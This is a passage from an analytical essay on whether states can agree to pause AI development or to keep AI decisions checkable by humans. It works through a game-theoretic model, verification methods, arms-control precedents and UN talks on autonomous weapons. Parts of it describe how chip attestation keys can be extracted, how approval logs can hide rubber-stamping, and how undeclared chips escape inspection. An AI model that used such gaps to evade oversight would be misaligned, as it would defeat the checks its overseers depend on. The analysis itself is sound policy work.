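where L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. A state that is behind has a higher L and therefore needs a stronger fear of losing control. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both did the same. By racing alone, the laggard raises its own chance from 12% to 38%, and it will pause only if C is at least 3.6. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1.4. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Above 3.6 both states pause, and neither has to trust the other, because the frontrunner would pause anyway. A clear lead therefore makes a joint pause harder to reach but easier to keep.

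A smaller prize for winning also helps. If W falls to 0.7, equal rivals can sustain a pause once C reaches 0.8.

### Can a state pause and still win?

The most questionable assumption is that a state can pause, run no risk, and still win the race. In the table, a state that pauses alone wins 18% of the time, but if pausing means stopping work, that state should never beat a rival that races. Its payoff is then −0.15·C, compared with 0.425 − 0.15·C if it races too. Racing is better by 0.425 however bad the loss of control would be, so fear of that loss would not make a state pause alone. A joint pause is more robust. If it is still worth 0.5 to each state, neither gains by breaking it once C is above 2.3.

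The original assumption suits a checkability requirement better than a moratorium, because a state that requires human checks still builds and uses AI and may well win. But the requirement would not be perfectly safe, since people miss things. If human checks left a 5% risk, equal rivals would keep them only when C was above 2.7.

In the model, both states also have the same known cost and the same 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues took from expert surveys. Governments, however, act on their own estimates. If racing brought the same speed but a government put the risk at 5%, C would have to be at least 6.8 before that government would pause in response to the other's pause. At 1%, C would have to be about 38.

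Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite open letters, American polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. This is fairly weak evidence about the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and American polls don't measure what Chinese leaders think. The Qiushi essay, which appeared six months after the paper, supports their view better than most of the evidence they cite.

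Rendall and colleagues agree that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, but they are less confident that the countries will act on it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close, and they may see defeat as almost as bad as extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials who thought "Better dead than Red" in the Cold War could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Such officials have a C near zero in the moratorium model, and they race.

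A state that is falling behind could also attack, an option the model omits. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They consider war more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This complicates inspection, because an inspector who confirms that a rival is about to win may cause the panic the agreement was meant to prevent.

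Their most practical suggestion is that states share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that developed a better way for people to check AI plans would have a similar reason to share it, since a rival's loss of control would harm that government too. But a controllable AI is also a more useful weapon, so officials may prefer to keep the best tools secret.

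### What could an inspector confirm?

Sharing tools doesn't reveal whether a rival uses them. In the moratorium model, equal states with C = 5 will pause if each is at least 20% sure that the other is pausing too. With C = 2, they need to be 79% sure. Rough inspections may therefore be enough if both governments are very worried, but moderately worried governments need good ones.

Roussel and colleagues mention verification only in a footnote, but other researchers have worked out several methods. These vary a lot in how ready they are:

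| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | How mature the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales | Usable now, but weak for small or hidden sites |
| How much computing went into a model | Records stored on the chips | Research stage |
| Whether a model can reason at length without text | Reading its code | Easy with access |
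| Whether that same model is the one running | Digital fingerprints, secure chips | In commercial use, but not safe from a state that owns the building |
| Whether someone approved a plan before the AI acted | Signed and timed logs | Ordinary technology, for declared systems only |
| Whether that person understood the plan | Interviews, planted bad plans | Untried between states |

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yo Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been used to train. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the chip's owner would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from some of the chips, then rerun short stretches of the recorded training to see whether the results matched.

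Inspecting chips works much better for detecting banned training runs than for detecting agents that run without human approval. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them for a banned training run. An inspector who examines 150 random chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since 1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95. If the country uses only 200 chips to run agents without human approval, the inspector would need to examine about 15,000 for the same chance. The inspector can't sample chips that the country never declared. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let states build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make counting chips less useful.

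Inspectors would also need to know that the model they had examined was the one in use. Some commercial chips can sign a statement about which software they are running. But in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys used to sign these statements. A cryptographic proof can instead show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. zkLLM, a 2024 method, took up to 15 minutes to generate such a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for an agent that acts every few seconds.

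In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance by combining six largely independent methods, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that many of these have yet to be built or seriously tested. Whistleblowers seem especially valuable for enforcing a requirement that humans can check AI strategies, because a reviewer could report being told to approve everything, which no chip would record.

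Approval logs can't show whether anyone read the plans before approving them. Inside a company, an auditor can ask staff to explain their work or secretly submit a bad proposal to see whether they reject it. A government would be very unlikely to let a rival's inspector check its war plans in either way, because a war plan is not much use once the rival has read it.

States could therefore verify only a narrower version of the requirement. They could agree that AI systems above a certain size run only on declared chips, have a design that needs readable text for long reasoning, and cannot act until a signed approval is at least 30 minutes old. Inspectors could check the timing of approvals and actions without seeing the plans. The compulsory wait removes the speed advantage of rubber-stamping, so a state that doesn't read the plans saves only the reviewers' labour. Such a rule could work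 for AI research and perhaps for slow military planning, but no state would accept it for missile defence.

### Restraints that held and restraints that failed

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None has held an atmospheric test since, despite decades of intense rivalry. Each could detect the others' explosions from abroad by the flash and the fallout. They left underground tests out of the treaty largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government offered two or three. The treaty was also fairly easy to keep, because all three countries kept testing underground.

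A rule for submarines collapsed much faster. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until they had brought its crew and passengers to safety. To do this, a submarine had to surface, which exposed it to guns and aircraft and gave the ship time to radio for help. Germany accepted the protocol, but one of its submarines torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the Second World War. The United States, which had gone to war in 1917 largely over such attacks, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

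A requirement for human approval of each shot in combat looks a lot like the submarine rule. The crew must wait while an enemy may be about to kill them, and the enemy can't see whether they waited. A limit on how states design their largest models is closer to the test ban, as long as inspectors can detect a breach and states can still do most of what they want in other ways.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more discouraging precedent for a promise that officials will understand what they approve. It included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet leaders apparently believed that the United States was cheating too.

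### The promise about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

This is the closest China and the United States have come to jointly accepting a checkability requirement, and it requires little of them. A country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike doesn't have to fire within minutes, so it gains little by letting a machine decide. The statements don't provide for inspections or define control. They also cover only the decision to fire, so a president who had ten minutes to act on a warning written by an AI system would still comply.

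Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, especially a weaker one that was falling behind. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, which could launch a counterattack if a first strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to give the final order. The Soviet Union seems to have wanted a person to make that decision even though it feared losing its whole leadership. This is some evidence that governments value human control over nuclear weapons for its own sake.

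### Talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiations on other weapons have moved slowly. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban would in effect require that humans can check these weapons. In August 2026, ahead of the latest talks, it published a working paper on the contents of a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026).

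*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that a UN group of government experts adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Arab News, 2026). A shared definition doesn't restrict anything, but it is useful because states can't accuse each other of breaking a rule if they disagree about what it covers.

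Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. After a week of talks in November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

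The supporters could leave that forum and write a treaty of their own. There are enough of them, since 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Campaigners and friendly governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined the ban without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty reduced the use of mines and made them disreputable. But in 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw. They argued that they could not safely give up a weapon that Russia was free to use against them.
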